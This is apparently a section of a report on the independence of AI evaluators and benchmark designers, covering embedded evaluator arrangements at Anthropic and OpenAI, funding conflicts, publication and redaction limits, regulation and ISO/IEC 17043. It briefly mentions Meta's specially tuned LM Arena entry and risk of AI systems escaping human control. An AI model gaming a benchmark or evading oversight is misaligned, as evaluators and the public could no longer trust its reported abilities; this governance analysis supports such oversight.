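Governments can also be on bad terms with a developer. Transformer reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while another defence agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model. It also reports that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then reversed the decision as he was joining. Burns's recent ties to two developers might have meant he had to stay out of many decisions. Even so, a department can influence a testing body by choosing its director.

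Secrecy makes this worse. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued US agencies for revealing so little about their tests of frontier models. The two sides reached an agreement in September 2026, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

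Benchmark designers who use a government tester should ask it for the same things they would ask of a company, including a published method and a log of who saw the tasks. A comparison between countries would be more convincing if testers from two governments with different interests ran it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access is useful because tests of a finished model, shortly before release, can't catch problems that start earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally.

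Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced one such arrangement in October, with the non-profit METR. It defines independence as both financial and operational, so evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) also reports the terms. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Two of them published detailed terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

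| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
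| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

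All three evaluators can tell readers when the company's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

These terms protect an evaluator's verdict better than the evidence for it. Anthropic's categories of restricted information include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The last category could cover much of what a technical reader would want to know. Transluce can examine internal models but can publish results only on released ones, so it could not publish an alarming finding about a model that was still internal.

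The power to delay publication is a separate one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company asked in its September principles for time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but delaying a benchmark score mostly helps the company. The developers in Baack and colleagues' study each released about one model a month, so a 90-day delay could hold back a bad score until the developer had released three newer models.

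### Who pays, and who chooses

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's AI to large companies, so Accenture has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to look safe. A designer who asks only whether an evaluator owns shares would miss this interest.

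Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is even less separate from the developer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that helps to build a system shouldn't also score it.

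In all these arrangements, the company chooses its evaluator. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Checking for security risks is reasonable, but an outsider should screen for conflicts, because a company under assessment has no reason to object to an evaluator who is too friendly to it.

### The critics and the companies

Critics of the OpenAI programme mostly object to its narrow access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees are useful because they point out what an assessor has missed. If employees OpenAI has not approved contact Apollo's team,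 the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce agrees with the critics on the facts and says its access is not "employee-like", but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its government examiners. Gyges adds that METR's social ties to AI companies' staff would probably disqualify it under the independence rules for accountants. Withdrawal is the more serious problem for a benchmark, because organisers can replace a marker who has a conflict of interest but can't replace a developer's permission. Bak-Coleman similarly warns that the hope of future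 access can influence a current evaluation.

The companies want control mainly to protect their trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said the laboratories feared evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

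The fear is reasonable, but the second measure, limiting evaluators to one laboratory at a time, has drawbacks. Pham-Kanter's study of drug advisers detected a bias only among those tied to a single company, and the limit would give evaluators that kind of tie. It would also prevent them from running a benchmark that compares several companies' internal models.

A company can also have different terms with different evaluators. Anthropic has acknowledged that it approves reports from newer evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). A designer who reads that a company "works with independent evaluators" should therefore ask to see the terms for the specific evaluator involved.

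METR's November 2026 reports show what an evaluator can and can't do under such terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the reports, a far broader right than the October announcement describes. METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, so an older agreement may have applied. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

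Even so, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator under tight control would have found that hard to publish. But the redactions still prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning in METR's main assessment.

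Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that transparent evidence matters more than who the evaluator is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so a trusted expert's private opinion can't substitute for evidence that others can examine. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

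A benchmark is easier to check than a risk assessment because a second tester can run the same tasks. Its organiser should therefore refuse any contract that lets a developer redact or delay a score. The organiser can still let the developer correct factual errors and remove security details from the accompanying text.

### What official rules cover

Most official rules on independence concern auditors, and few reach the people who write benchmarks.

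The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that benchmark designers be independent of developers. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on general-purpose models, and its tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods, "including through benchmarks". Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each publishes a declaration of interests. Outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same criteria. These rules therefore cover people who design benchmarks for the panel, but not a university or company that designs one for itself.

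Panel members must be independent of *every* provider. Read strictly, this would exclude a chemist who advises a start-up with a small AI product, even if the panel were assessing only the largest models. The EU can recruit from a whole continent to fill a panel of at most 60 members. A benchmark in a narrow speciality has fewer candidates, so it would do better to require independence only from the developers it ranks and their competitors.

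California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify the safety practices of AI developers. The attorney general would consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry and could withdraw approval if a later change compromised that independence. The requirement would therefore apply to the whole organisation and continue after approval. The bill applied to certifiers, so it would affect a benchmark's designers only if a certifier wrote or commissioned the benchmark.

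An Illinois proposal, introduced as SB 3261 and HB 4705, would check whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer. A company could pass this check even if it designed a benchmark that favours its own model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. The commitments apply to developers, not benchmark designers. A company could keep its pledge in full and still choose, pay and restrict its auditor on terms like those in the table.

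### A standard for people who make tests

The nearest existing standard for benchmark designers is ISO/IEC 17043, which covers *proficiency testing* of laboratories. A provider sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. If 50 laboratories measure the lead in identical bottles of water, for example, the provider can see which laboratories are unreliable. The provider resembles a benchmark's designer, custodian and scorer combined, and the laboratories resemble the developers.

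The current edition, from 2023, requires providers to be impartial and to keep looking for threats to their impartiality, including ones that arise from ownership, finances and contracts. The 2010 edition also contained more specific rules that a benchmark could copy:

- The provider could hire others for parts of the work, but not for planning the test, judging performance or approving the final report.
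- The provider had to take reasonable precautions against collusion and falsified results, and plan what to do if it suspected either.
- The provider had to tell laboratories to treat the test sample as they would treat most of their routine samples.

The last rule would have barred Meta's specially tuned entry on LM Arena, because customers did not receive that version. The first rule would stop an organiser from presenting itself as the independent designer while a sponsor's staff choose the tasks.

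The standard, ISO/IEC 17043, fits AI benchmarks poorly in one respect. Proficiency testing normally keeps laboratories' identities confidential so that they can correct mistakes without embarrassment, whereas benchmarks are meant to publish named scores. Developers therefore have far more to gain from influencing a benchmark than a water laboratory does from influencing its proficiency testing provider. ISO/IEC 17043 doesn't oblige benchmark designers to follow it, but a sponsor could write the standard's impartiality rules into the contract and have an outside assessor check compliance.
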